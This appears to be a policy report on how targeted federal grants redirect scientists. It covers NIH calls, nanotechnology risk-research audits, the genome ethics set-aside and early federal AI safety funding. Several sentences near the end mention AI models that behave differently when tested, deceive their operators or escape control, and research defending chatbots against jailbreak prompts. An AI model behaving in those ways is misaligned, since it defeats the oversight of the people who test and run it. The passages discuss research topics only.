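Myers uses 20.2 million pairs of potential applicants and calls to estimate what raises the chance that the scientist in a pair applied. The average chance was about 5.5 in 10,000. The effect of money is hard to isolate because a large budget attracts rivals as well as the scientist in question. Myers therefore controls for the number of rivals a scientist would have expected, since the actual number also reflects a call's appeal for reasons missing from the data. He first predicts each scientist's chance of applying from the call's budget and its similarity to the scientist's past work. He then adds up the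 predictions for everyone else and runs the model again with that total included. The method assumes that one scientist's similarity to a call has no direct effect on what other scientists do.

The appendix to the published article includes these estimates, from a version that judges similarity by the past five years of a scientist's papers:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in applications per 10,000 pairs, ignoring rivals | Same, allowing for rivals |
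|---|---|---|
| Money in the call | +2.4 | +4.1 |
| Similarity to the scientist's past work | +16.2 | +17.5 |
| Expected rivals | not included | −4.8 |

Accounting for rivals nearly doubles the estimated response to money, but similarity to the call still matters about four times as much. The response is concentrated among the scientists closest to the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1 percent for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

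An example from the appendix shows how short a distance one standard deviation is. Suppose a virologist has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be about one standard deviation closer to that work than the average NIH applicant's next project is. A project at the average distance would be something like testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. An outsider would hardly call that a change of subject, yet Myers finds that the virologist would need about four times as much expected grant money to be as willing to take it on as the dengue project.

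Expected money is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20 percent chance at $2 million expects $400,000. Quadrupling that would take, for example, a 40 percent chance at $4 million.

The 2018 working paper estimated that a one-standard-deviation change in similarity takes a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million per year. The published appendix keeps the fourfold figure. Myers also reports an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that 10 percent more money changes similarity by about 1 percent. At that rate, a fourfold increase, which adds 300 percent, changes similarity by about 30 percent. That matches ACSH's description of a one-standard-deviation move as a field "30% less" similar. Few funding calls are four times as generous as the alternatives, so the estimate involves some extrapolation and is probably better as a guide to scale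 than as an exact price.

Some of this cost is for equipment, since single instruments in biomedical laboratories often cost more than $100,000. The rest comes from specialized knowledge and scientists' preferences about what to work on. The cost also has some benefit, because if everyone could switch easily, people would crowd into whatever was popular. Myers points out that scientists who are stuck in a field are useful if that field later becomes valuable.

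Success rates and award sizes also suggest that scientists find it hard to change direction. If changing direction were no harder than continuing their current work, they would enter targeted calls until these paid no better than ordinary competitions. Instead, applicants to targeted calls were more likely to win, and their awards were 8 to 9 percent larger than comparable ordinary ones. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, the gap was 12 to 22 percent. This reasoning overstates the difficulty if scientists avoid targeted calls for some other reason, such as a dislike of being told what to study.

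### What the premium buys

Targeted grants cost more, but Myers argues that more productive scientists pursue them, which may more than offset the extra cost. He compares 4,949 applications to targeted calls with 29,488 ordinary ones. After the funding decision, the targeted applicants published an average of 10.3 papers as first or last author, and the ordinary applicants 9.0. If a targeted grant costs 9 percent more and comes with 14 percent more papers, each paper costs slightly less.

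These raw counts include losing applicants, so Myers also estimates the effect of winning, using how far each application fell from the funding line. In ACSH's summary of the working paper, targeted grants raised publications by 16 to 24 percent, with no difference in journal quality. It is less clear why the targeted applicants were more productive, since the two groups had published almost the same number of papers beforehand (17.3 for the targeted applicants and 17.5 for the others). Myers limits his conclusions to the scale on which NIH used targeted calls at the time. If most of the budget went to such calls, the agency would have to recruit people who fit them less well.

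Accounts differ on whether the scientists stayed in their new areas. Myers reports that the changes of direction persist. ACSH, describing the earlier version, says many researchers return to their old interests once the award ends, and two economists interpret the published article similarly in a Swedish study. Myers's appendix follows winners for only five years after the decision, about the length of one grant plus a year, so even on the favorable reading it can't show that the changes are permanent.

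*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), the Swedish study, also raises the question of whether winning a grant changes the direction of anyone's research at all. It covers 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018 and, unlike most studies, has a list of the rejected applicants. Mancuso and Broström matched the applicants with scientists who could have applied but didn't, and used software to measure how close each person's papers were to the text of the call.

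Applicants' work moved toward the call's topic more than non-applicants' work did. But applicants who won funding moved no faster than those who lost, and differences in output after the call did not explain this. The lack of a shift was most striking among winners who were men or junior scientists.

Mancuso and Broström had expected some unsuccessful applicants to move toward the call's topic, because writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they may keep using with other funding. If that is what happened, a call can redirect more people than it funds. But these applicants may have applied because they were already moving toward the topic, and they would look the same as applicants whom the call inspired. The same problem complicates Popp and colleagues' results on energy grants.

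The Swedish result is an average over a small set of funding calls by one foundation, and the study could have missed a small difference. Myers does find a significant change of direction among NIH winners. But a legislator should be cautious about assuming that every scientist who wins a targeted grant changed direction because of it.

### What professors say they would do

Surveys can also address this question by asking scientists how they would respond to money they did not apply for. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a hypothetical grant to a nationally representative sample of research professors at about 150 large American institutions. They randomized its size, up to $2 million, and its length, up to ten years. The professors, who could spend the grant on any project, chose from five changes they might make, including taking more risk, working faster,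 and starting projects less related to their current work.

Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent shifted the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand what they were already doing, and smaller grants made them more likely to explore.

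Given that last result, a law that makes grants bigger without specifying a research subject seems likely to produce larger laboratories that keep studying the same topics.

Professors also cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant as

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the duration in years, α is a scaling factor for each researcher, and γ is the weight on money. They estimate γ at about 0.8, so a 1 percent larger grant is worth nearly four times as much to a professor as a 1 percent longer one. For a grant of $1 million over five years, this works out to giving up about $50,000 for a sixth year.

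The answers are hypothetical, and people may misjudge what they would do with a windfall. Myers and Tham discuss an earlier comparison by Azoulay and colleagues, which found that biomedical scientists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were more likely to change direction than scientists with NIH grants. But the two groups applied for and won different awards, so the difference may come from the scientists rather than the grants. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design works mainly by changing who applies, which is also how Myers explains the productivity of targeted grants.

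### Training new scientists

If established scientists are expensive to move, funders can train new ones instead. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) present preliminary estimates of how the Department of Energy's research funding affects the number of PhD graduates. They counted dissertations on energy technologies such as solar, batteries, nuclear fission and coal at 191 American institutions from 1980 to 2020. Universities receive 40 to 60 percent of the department's research funding, so an effect on students is plausible.

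Because high oil prices can raise both funding and the number of dissertations, Dugoua and colleagues use the gap between what the department requested for each technology and what Congress appropriated. The department starts work on its request more than a year before Congress finishes the budget, and the final sum often differs for reasons unrelated to science. The study gives the example of Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. In 2011 Congress funded a fossil fuel program that the department hadn't proposed.

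Some of these gaps are predictable, since the department can guess what Congress likes and ask accordingly. Dugoua and colleagues therefore predict each appropriation from the request, which party controlled the White House and each chamber, and whether the technology is a fossil fuel. They count only the unpredicted part as a surprise, then add up the surprises over the years, giving older money less weight. Because some technologies tend to get larger surprises than others, they also shuffle the surprises among technologies and years many times, calculate the average each technology would receive by chance, and subtract it.

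What remains goes into this relationship:

log(dissertations in a year) = β × log(accumulated funding) + controls

They estimate β at around 0.2 to 0.4, which means that 10 percent more accumulated funding for a technology leads to 2 to 4 percent more dissertations on it. Each additional dissertation costs $3 million to $6 million, so an extra $100 million would produce 17 to 33 new PhDs.

The predictions explain 92 to 96 percent of the variation in appropriations, so the estimate relies on the remaining 4 to 8 percent. It also depends on the demanding assumption that Congress knows no more than the department about which technologies are about to succeed. That assumption would be in doubt if energy lobbyists bring Congress useful scientific information, as Hegde and Sampat suggest disease lobbyists do.

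Relabeling could also inflate the count. The study finds energy dissertations by looking for energy terms in titles and abstracts. When Dugoua and colleagues tested their word list on patents, it caught 36 percent of the patents officially classed as energy, and 62 percent of the patents it flagged were in that class. Constant errors would not matter much, but if students add the word "solar" when solar money is plentiful, β will be too high. Some of the new energy PhDs would otherwise have written dissertations on something else, so some of the increase in energy came at the expense of other fields. Newcomers are also not always easier to attract. In earlier work by Dugoua and Gerarden, cited in the slides, new inventors were less responsive than inventors already working on clean energy.

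On a crude comparison, the two routes cost about the same. Moving one biomedical scientist by one standard deviation costs $4 million (an extra $1 million a year over a four-year grant), and a new energy PhD costs $3 million to $6 million. The fields differ, and in both cases the money also pays for research. But the established scientist moves only to a similar topic, such as from one monkey vaccine to another, while the student may spend a whole career on the new subject. For a subject far from existing expertise, funding students looks like much better value, provided that the sponsor can wait and the graduates stay in the field.

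### Alzheimer's research

Alzheimer's disease is a useful case for studying both routes because two modest laws preceded a large rise in spending. The National Alzheimer's Project Act of 2011 required a national plan and created an advisory council. A 2014 law required NIH to send Congress its own annual estimate of what Alzheimer's research needed. Neither law provided research money. But according to *The Alzheimer's Association TrialMatch*, federal funding for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose more than sevenfold in a decade and now exceeds $3.8 billion a year. Funding therefore started at roughly half a billion dollars, so most of the growth came after the second law.

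If the number of applicants had stayed the same, a sevenfold increase in funding would have been more than enough to move a typical scientist by one standard deviation. That would have brought in people who studied aging or other brain diseases, and probably few from more distant fields. But more people applied, so each applicant's expected funding rose less than sevenfold.

The spending total doesn't show how many of the funded researchers were new to the subject, because researchers already in the field can also use a great deal of money by running bigger projects, such as clinical trials. The National Institute on Aging, the NIH institute that leads Alzheimer's research, supports almost 500 active trials and 35 research centers. A proper test would check whether each person who won an Alzheimer's grant after 2014 had previously published on dementia and, if not, record what they had studied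 instead. It would also have to separate mid-career scientists from first-time grant winners.

There are signs that some established scientists are moving into dementia research and that some newcomers are entering it. *Building Scientific Collaborations in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Gaugler, Urbanski and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Minnesota group that formed in the context of this funding. The group drew up a matrix of its members' interests to find places where faculty, postdocs and students from different disciplines could work on dementia together. For established faculty, this is a smaller step than changing fields, since they can contribute an existing skill to someone else's dementia project.

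The evidence on young scientists is a little firmer. AFAR's *Small Research Grant Program for the Next Generation of Researchers* dates the National Institute on Aging's small grants for new Alzheimer's researchers to 2018, seven years after the first law. For a separate award, NACC's *2025 New Investigator Award Winners* reports 138 eligible proposals from early-career scientists at 34 of the 36 federally supported Alzheimer's centers. NACC, which coordinates data for those centers, and the Alzheimer's Association could fund 23 of them, or one in six. Many of the applicants had probably trained in Alzheimer's laboratories, though, so they were not necessarily new to the subject.

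Their funding was also easily interrupted. NACC's five-year federal grant ended on May 31, 2026, and *New Investigator Award Program* explains that the center could not offer the awards that year because its funding was up for renewal. A scientist with a permanent job can wait out a gap like that more easily than someone two years past a doctorate.

### Five-year laws and six-year degrees

An established scientist who already works on topics close to a funding call can write a proposal in a few months and, if it wins, start the work within about a year. Students take much longer to enter the field. Blume-Kohout and Clack, who studied the growth of NIH's budget from 1998 to 2003, note that doctorates in the biomedical sciences often take six years or more. The extra money raised pay and employment for biomedical scientists, but a student who entered graduate school in 2000 because jobs were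 plentiful would have finished around 2006, after the growth had ended.

Most research laws authorize money for about five years. If the first appropriation arrives a year after a law passes and grants go out a year later, a student who then joins a funded laboratory will graduate about eight years after the law passed, three years after the authorization has run out. Until then, the laboratories mostly compete for researchers who are already trained. Dugoua and colleagues cite work by the economist Austan Goolsbee on the risk that a subsidy will mainly raise scientists' salaries if the number of scientists can't grow.

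The delay also affects how to judge a law. A review after three years, the interval that Congress first set for the nanotechnology program, can detect scientists who moved from nearby topics, but almost none of the students. If those scientists later return to their earlier topics, as some accounts of the NIH calls suggest, the review will include their temporary gain but come too early to include the lasting gain from students.

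Legislators can design a program to attract either established scientists or newcomers. To get quick results from established scientists, an agency can request work close to what a neighboring field already does, although the closer the work is, the less those scientists will change their research. Fellowships for newcomers should cover the whole doctorate, with the money committed at the start, because Congress may authorize funding for a student's final years and then not provide it.

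## Whether money reserved for risk research goes to risk research

The 2003 nanotechnology law drew scientists to the field and also asked some of them to study its dangers. It is the closest precedent for AI safety because, in both fields, the people who study the dangers depend on the same agencies, and often the same instruments, as the people who build the products. The law set no amount for risk research, so Congress had to rely on the agencies' reports to learn how much they were funding.

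### What the auditors found

Some nanoparticles are small enough to enter cells, and some studies found that carbon nanotubes damaged the lungs of animals, so there were good reasons to ask for research on the risks. For fiscal year 2006, the National Nanotechnology Initiative reported $37.7 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks, about 3 percent of its $1.3 billion total. A project counted only if its primary purpose was to understand or address those risks.

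For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors read abstracts and grant applications for 119 projects at the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of the money. If a project looked doubtful, they discussed it with the agency and changed their verdict when the agency made a good case. They still rejected 22 projects, worth $6.5 million, or 18 percent of what the five agencies reported. (The summary rounds this to about 20 percent.)

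Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology against some other hazard. NSF had counted work on better filters for water and gases, and on cleaning up contaminated soil. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had counted sensors that detect toxic gases. These projects may be worthwhile, but developing a better water filter doesn't show whether the material in it is safe to swallow.

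Four years later, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) repeated the exercise. Reported risk research had grown from about $38 million to $90 million by 2010. The auditors reviewed 236 projects at seven agencies and found 43, again 18 percent, that were not clearly directed at risk. That is a softer verdict than in 2008, when they said the projects did not belong. The table shows the projects that failed each review and their share of each agency's money:

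| Agency | 2006 projects | Share of money | 2010 projects | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 20 of 66 | 30% | 20 of 49 | 37% |
| NIST | 0 of 2 | 0% | 6 of 11 | 53% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not in total | – | 9 of 29 | 28% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 32 | 5% |
| NIH | 0 of 18 | 0% | 3 of 58 | 5% |
| NIOSH | 2 of 23 | 2% | 2 of 49 | 1% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Not in total | – | 0 of 8 | 0% |
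| All reviewed | 22 of 119 | 18% | 43 of 236 | 17% |

NSF accounts for most of the problem in both years. It funds all kinds of science, so it can easily end up with projects only marginally related to the subject. Most agencies whose main job is protecting health or the environment passed, but the FDA did not.

The growth in risk research looks real. Spending that passed the auditors' test rose from $30.5 million to $76.0 million. The later figure includes two agencies missing from the earlier one and about $8 million in one-time stimulus money at NIH. Even without those additions, the total roughly doubled before inflation. About the same share of spending failed the test in both years, so mislabeling can't explain the increase. That is a better record than that of federal climate spending, whose largest jump coincided with wider definitions.

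Neither audit examined whether the projects would have happened without the law. Advocacy groups were campaigning for more risk research, and the House science committee held hearings on it in 2006 and 2007, so the law was probably only partly responsible for the projects.

### Why the agencies miscounted

Many of the rejected projects had started under an older system of categories. From 2001 to 2004, the initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The categories adopted in 2005 to comply with the new law had no equivalent. Program managers told GAO that they put these projects under risk because no other category fit better.

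The agencies also had no rule for dividing a project that belonged under two headings. NSF ran 16 large nanotechnology centers, many of which did some risk research, and counted part of their budgets toward the risk total. Nobody outside the agencies checked individual projects, because the White House budget office reviewed only the totals.

By 2010 the agencies were counting risk research differently. NSF officials said they counted projects with some relevance to risk, a much looser standard than primary purpose. NIOSH and the FDA counted all their nanotechnology research, reasoning that their missions were about safety. NIST and NSF split mixed projects between categories, while NIH had to assign each one to a single category. New drugs were especially hard to classify. Federal law requires evidence that a drug is both safe and effective, and the written definition did not make clear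 whether a study of how well a nanotechnology drug works was risk research.

Most of the errors probably came from honest confusion, as these explanations suggest. But the explanations came largely from the officials who had done the counting, and few officials would admit to an auditor that they had deliberately inflated a total.

The agencies also left relevant work out of the initiative's total. Between 2004 and 2007 the FDA paid for 15 studies of possible health risks, including whether the titanium dioxide in sunscreen passes through skin, and none were counted. NIH's research on delivering drugs with nanoparticles produced information about toxicity, but the agency classified it elsewhere because studying toxicity was not the research's main purpose. GAO did not estimate how much work was left out.

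In 2008 the auditors recommended better guidance on what to count. John Marburger, the President's science adviser, replied that the agencies already had perhaps more guidance on this subject than on any other area of federal research. He added that small differences in reporting did not harm coordination between agencies, which the audit had praised. That was a fair point about coordination, but an 18 percent error matters because Congress also needed to know whether the money was paying for risk research.

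His office agreed to discuss the matter with the agencies but never issued new guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO did the same with two recommendations from 2012, one for public research targets and one for an estimate of the research's cost. In 2016 an official of the initiative told GAO that neither existed, apart from some information in older plans and the annual budget figures.

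### A stricter count

The auditors accepted the government's definition and checked whether projects met it. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, applied a narrower definition. Andrew Maynard was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a partnership between the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The initiative first estimated its risk research at $100 million a year. After critics objected, it cut the figure to $38.5 million but did not publish a list of the projects it had counted. Maynard's group built its own list from what the agencies would disclose.

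It found $30.6 million a year of research with any relevance to risk, of which only $10.8 million was highly relevant, meaning it specifically addressed the dangers of engineered nanomaterials. For NSF, the initiative counted $24.0 million, while the highly relevant research came to $2.5 million. The comparison is imperfect because the two counts covered periods nine months apart, some agencies did not cooperate, and the initiative counted some three-year grants in full. Maynard argued that these differences could not account for a gap of almost $28 million.

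He was also an advocate for risk research funding, and a low count helped his case. He wanted at least $100 million for targeted risk research over two years, led by agencies such as NIOSH, where he had worked for five years.

In February 2008 the initiative finally published a list of 246 projects under way in 2006, with a combined cost of $68 million. The Environmental Defense Fund (2008), an advocacy group, complained that the list had no dollar figures for individual projects and included clearly irrelevant ones, such as "Diffraction Studies of Glasses, Liquids, and Nanoclusters". According to a note in the National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology*, the list went beyond the 130 projects behind the annual budget figure partly because it included research on instruments and medical applications.

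In his testimony to the House science committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) graded all 246 projects by their published abstracts. Only 62 earned the top grade, which was for work that explicitly focused on the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology. The second grade was for applied or basic research with substantial and explicit relevance to those implications, and the two lowest were for research with some or marginal relevance. One project in the bottom grade was the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, to which Maynard attributed $28.6 million a year.

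He then graded the larger list that his own group had compiled, which included relevant projects the initiative had missed. As a result, there are at least six totals for federal risk research in 2006:

| Count | Test for inclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative's list of 246 projects | Some relevance to risk | $68 million |
| Maynard's own list | High or substantial relevance | $37.8 million |
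| Initiative's budget report | Primary purpose, judged by agencies | $37.7 million |
| GAO's audit of five agencies | Primary purpose, judged by auditors | $30.5 million |
| Maynard's own list | High relevance | $20.4 million |
| Initiative's list, graded by Maynard | High relevance | $12.8 million |

Maynard's total for research of high or substantial relevance almost exactly matches the initiative's. The match is partly luck, because the two lists contain different projects, but it suggests that much of the dispute was over how relevant a project had to be to count as risk research. The stricter standard makes more sense for money that a law reserves for risk research, because basic science and applications already had the other 97 percent of the budget.

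The last factor in the accounting rule is the share of the money that is truly on topic. The audits suggest about 0.8, and Maynard's 2006 count suggests about 0.3. NSF's shares are lower, at 0.6 to 0.7 by the auditors' test and 0.1 by Maynard's, and they are the most relevant to a law that gives NSF the main role in AI safety research. All of these shares are only a starting point, because they describe all the reported money rather than just the additional part.

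Maynard graded strictly, but he still made mistakes. His top grade includes a NIST project on single-photon sources and detectors, which is hard to reconcile with his definition, and a $948,000 NIH program on asthma near the border. Because he published a grade for each project, readers can find these errors and disagree.

### Whether it was the right risk research

Money can go to real risk research and still miss important risks. Of the 97 projects that passed the first audit, only five studied people's exposure to nanomaterials, and none measured the general population's exposure from industry or consumer products. Of the 25 projects on the environment, three addressed the need that the agencies later ranked first, and 11 addressed the one they ranked fourth. The agencies published that ranking in 2007, so it could not have guided projects already under way in 2006, but it shows how far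 the existing work was from the priorities they later set.

Maynard found 24 projects on the lungs and none on the digestive tract, although companies were selling nanomaterials in food and supplements. He wondered whether this reflected a judgment about risk or whether lung toxicologists were simply more active in the field. The second explanation fits what Myers found about the cost of changing research direction. If an agency invites risk research without naming the questions, most applicants will be specialists whose methods already suit the subject.

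### The genome project's set-aside

The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA from 1990 to 2003, reserved part of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of its work. James Watson, who led NIH's part of the project, announced the plan in 1988. NIH set the share at about 3 percent and soon raised it to 5. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for NIH's genome center, which could spend less only if its director certified to Congress that too few proposals had met the requirements of peer review. The Department of Energy, the other federal partner, reserved 3 percent of its own genome budget.

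This set-aside was easier to check than nanotechnology's risk total. The 5 percent applied to one center's budget, and officials spent it through a separate grant program. They decided how much to reserve before they chose the projects, so they did not have to search the sequencing grants afterward for any that touched on ethics. Ethics research was also easy to tell apart from sequencing research, since a study of whether insurers misuse genetic tests is clearly different from a study of how to sequence DNA faster. Risk research is harder to identify in nanotechnology, where a toxicologist and an engineer may both make the same nanoparticle.

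The program built a field by paying lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and physicians to work on questions such as genetic privacy and the use of genetic tests, and later by funding university centers that trained younger scholars. It continued after the project that created it ended.

Its effect on policy is less certain. In the early years, a working group of outside experts advised on the research and tried to shape policy. It published recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance and created a task force on genetic testing, whose 1997 report led to a federal advisory committee. But an outside evaluation in 1996 found that the group had too many roles and recommended moving policy advice to a separate body under the health secretary. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, 13 years after members introduced the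 first bill. Scholars funded by the program had helped document the problem, but patient groups and the genome project's leaders also lobbied for the ban.

In 2014 members of the genome institute's staff reviewed their own program and concluded that its studies had significantly influenced both genomics research and public policy. But the slow progress of the 2008 law suggests that good research seldom brings about a decision by itself. A set-aside can pay for research, but some agency or committee must also have the job of acting on the findings.

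### Rules for a risk set-aside

The nanotechnology record suggests that Congress should define risk research in the law and include an easy test for it. One possible test is whether a project would still be worth funding if the technology were harmless. If so, it would not count as risk research. This test would exclude developing a gas sensor but include studying whether inhaled nanotubes scar the lungs. In AI, it would exclude using a model to spot cracks in bridges but include studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

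The test is deliberately narrow and would exclude most work on making AI systems more reliable, which would be worth funding anyway but may also prevent harm. The definition could include a second category for such work, which agencies would report but not count toward the set-aside. Agencies misfiled the environmental projects partly because they had no other category for them. NSF's own definition of safety research needs the same kind of check.

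People outside the funding agency should do the classifying. Software like NIH's can't judge purpose, and it missed part of one nanotechnology risk grant because the description lacked the right keywords. Human readers can handle the number of projects. The first audit covered 119 projects in about eight months and also reviewed how the agencies set priorities and coordinated. Two readers could grade each project separately and publish their disagreements.

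Agencies should publish every project they count, with its abstract, its cost and the share of that cost assigned to risk. Maynard told Congress that any assessment without public data on individual projects was "worthless". The National Nanotechnology Initiative moved in this direction with its *Listing of FY 2009 nanotechnology-related environmental, health, and safety research projects*. But GAO found that the request behind that list used a broader definition than the annual budget report, so the list could not be used to verify the budget figure.

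These rules matter more when the law sets a fixed percentage. Maynard supported a provision in a 2008 draft bill that reserved at least 10 percent of nanotechnology funding for risk research. The agencies expected to report about 4 percent that year, or $59 million out of $1.4 billion. Reaching 10 percent would have taken another $80 million or so, and without a firm definition of risk research, the easiest way to find it would have been to relabel existing grants. A separate competition, like the one for the genome program, removes most of the temptation to relabel. An exception like the genome center's would let an agency fall short when it doesn't have enough good proposals.

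Congress should also put these requirements in the statute. The agencies still produce the annual spending report that the 2003 law required, but they never issued the better guidance that the auditors could only recommend.

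## What federal programs have done for AI safety research so far

AI safety research is risk research in the sense GAO's auditors used for nanotechnology. Its branches include alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and interpretability, which aims to explain a model's behavior by examining its internals. Control research aims to limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, and robustness research aims to keep systems reliable in unusual conditions and under attack. Federal programs have funded some work in each branch, but Congress has not yet reserved money for AI safety research by statute.

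### Who does the work

Much AI safety research happens at the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Philanthropists fund many of the nonprofit groups in the field. Universities also do research and train many of the people that the companies and nonprofits hire.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 people did nontechnical work such as policy, up from 100. The count leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety, so it probably excludes a professor with one safety project among five. The companies also have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that everyone focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

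Spending is harder to estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord put the worldwide total at $10 million to $50 million in 2020, when the field was much smaller. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at a federal AI center at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, 600 researchers would have cost roughly $210 million in 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because companies pay far more than the government and some of the work needs expensive computing, although graduate students cost less. The $210 million is therefore a low baseline for judging how much a federal program adds.

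### The 2020 law

The main research-directive law on AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress attached it to the annual defense bill, which became law in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The act set up a coordinating office in the White House, an interagency committee and an outside advisory committee. It also authorized these sums:

| Agency | 2021 ($ millions) | 2025 ($ millions) | Five-year total ($ millions) |
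|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 868 | 1,055 | 4,796 |
| Department of Energy | 200 | 262 | 1,150 |
| NIST | 64 | 94 | 391 |

The share of its authorized AI funding that NSF spent was typical of such laws. The small increase for AI in its 2026 budget request implies that it had been spending about $635 million a year on AI. That is 60 to 63 percent of what the act authorized for 2024 or 2025, slightly below the median of 70 percent for laws on a single subject. NIST's share was similar. Its authorizations ended after 2025, but appropriators directed it to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is 59 percent of the last authorized amount.

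Much of the $635 million would probably have come without the act. The White House had started an AI initiative by executive order in 2019. NSF announced its first seven national AI research institutes in August 2020, five months before the act directed agencies to support such institutes. The sum authorized for NSF in the first year roughly matched what the President had already requested. As with nanotechnology, Congress wrote a program into law after the agencies had begun it.

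The act described safety in broad terms but reserved no share of the money for it. It made leadership in "trustworthy" AI one of the initiative's purposes, and it ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. The statute lists a dozen such aspects, including safety, privacy, fairness and interpretability. A study of biased hiring software and a study of whether a model deceives its operators would fit the list equally well. The act also didn't require a separate count of safety spending, so the available totals don't show how much of the $635 million went to safety.

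One of the later institutes does specialize in trustworthy AI. NSF and NIST announced it in 2023, with $20 million in funding over five years, and the University of Maryland leads it. It studies AI in law and society, so much of its work has little to do with alignment.

The act's other products were documents and plans. NIST published its risk framework in January 2023. A task force created by the act designed a shared computing system for academic researchers, the National AI Research Resource, and in 2023 proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. NSF started a much smaller pilot in 2024. In June 2026 the resource still had no statute of its own. A House committee voted 29 to 0 for one that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

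The reviews that Congress ordered don't establish what the act did for AI safety. The National Academies studied AI's effect on the workforce, as the act required. The advisory committee's first report, in 2023, urged more money for NIST's AI work. Neither review examined the research projects individually, as GAO did for nanotechnology.

### A program that no law ordered

The clearest federal attempt to fund AI safety research before 2026 came from NSF rather than Congress. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the agency's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave $5 million of that. NSF and the foundation had negotiated for about a year, and people who worked to create the program considered the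 foundation's money essential, so it probably moved some of NSF's own $15 million toward safety. That $15 million was about 1 percent of NSF's AI spending over the two years, if that spending stayed near $635 million a year.

NSF planned to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to define safety for their system in plain English, name the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. Larger projects had to include experiments on a working system. The failures listed in the call included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes the alignment problem.

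NSF's call also excluded proposals that made a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. This rule blocks the easiest way to relabel ordinary AI research as safety research, since almost any improvement to an AI system makes some accident less likely. But it doesn't exclude all work that speeds up AI. A tool for looking inside a model, for example, can help a company find dangerous behavior and also help it build a stronger model.

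The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each. All of them appear to be on topic by NSF's definition, but far fewer would be under a narrower one. Only two of the project descriptions that NSF published are about generative AI. One, at Harvard, looks for mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, develops ways to check and enforce safety rules on AI that generates sequences. Most of the rest concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids or the theory of learning to control a machine.

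Those projects address real dangers, and most would pass the test suggested for nanotechnology. For example, there would be little reason to stress-test driving software if it could not crash. But a legislator worried about AI systems that deceive their operators or escape control would count perhaps two of the 11 projects, or 18 percent. The share of funding that is on topic, the last factor in the accounting rule, could therefore be close to 1 or below 0.2 for the same grants, depending on which standard is used.

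### Four winners before and after

The winners' papers give some idea of whether the program drew anyone to the subject. The discussion below is based on a few papers from four of the teams. It has no comparison group and is not a measurement like the one Popp and colleagues made for energy grants.

Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin had worked since 2017 on how image classifiers can recognize inputs unlike their training data, and her funded project is on the same subject. Her group has since applied the idea to language models, including in a 2024 method for detecting false statements in their output.

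Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA and Huan Zhang of Illinois published a method for proving limits on a neural network's output in 2018. After the award, they applied this kind of proof to the networks that steer robots. Hsieh's group also studied how to defend chatbots against prompts written to get around their safety training.

Hoang-Dung Tran of the University of Nebraska released software for verifying neural networks in 2020. NSF later gave his team a grant for "qualitative and quantitative" safety assessment. In May 2023, the month proposals were due, his group had presented a method for the quantitative part, which estimates the probability of an unsafe result.

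Madhur Behl of the University of Virginia, who was known for self-driving race cars, came closest to changing research topics. In 2024 his group published a paper, with the same title as the grant, on a method that trains simulated cars to cause collisions and then uses the failures to improve the driving software.

On this reading, the program mostly paid people who already worked on safety, as NSF defined it, to do more of it. Their earlier papers have the same aims, so this wasn't relabeling, but it wasn't much steering either. Li's and Hsieh's groups turned toward language models, but so did much of machine learning after ChatGPT, and the two groups might well have done so with any grant.

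The program also aimed to create a community of researchers, which would take longer than two rounds of grants. NSF has archived the call. The 2017 review of ARPA-E found little evidence that new research communities would last without funding, which gives some reason to doubt that the program will achieve this aim.

### AI Forge

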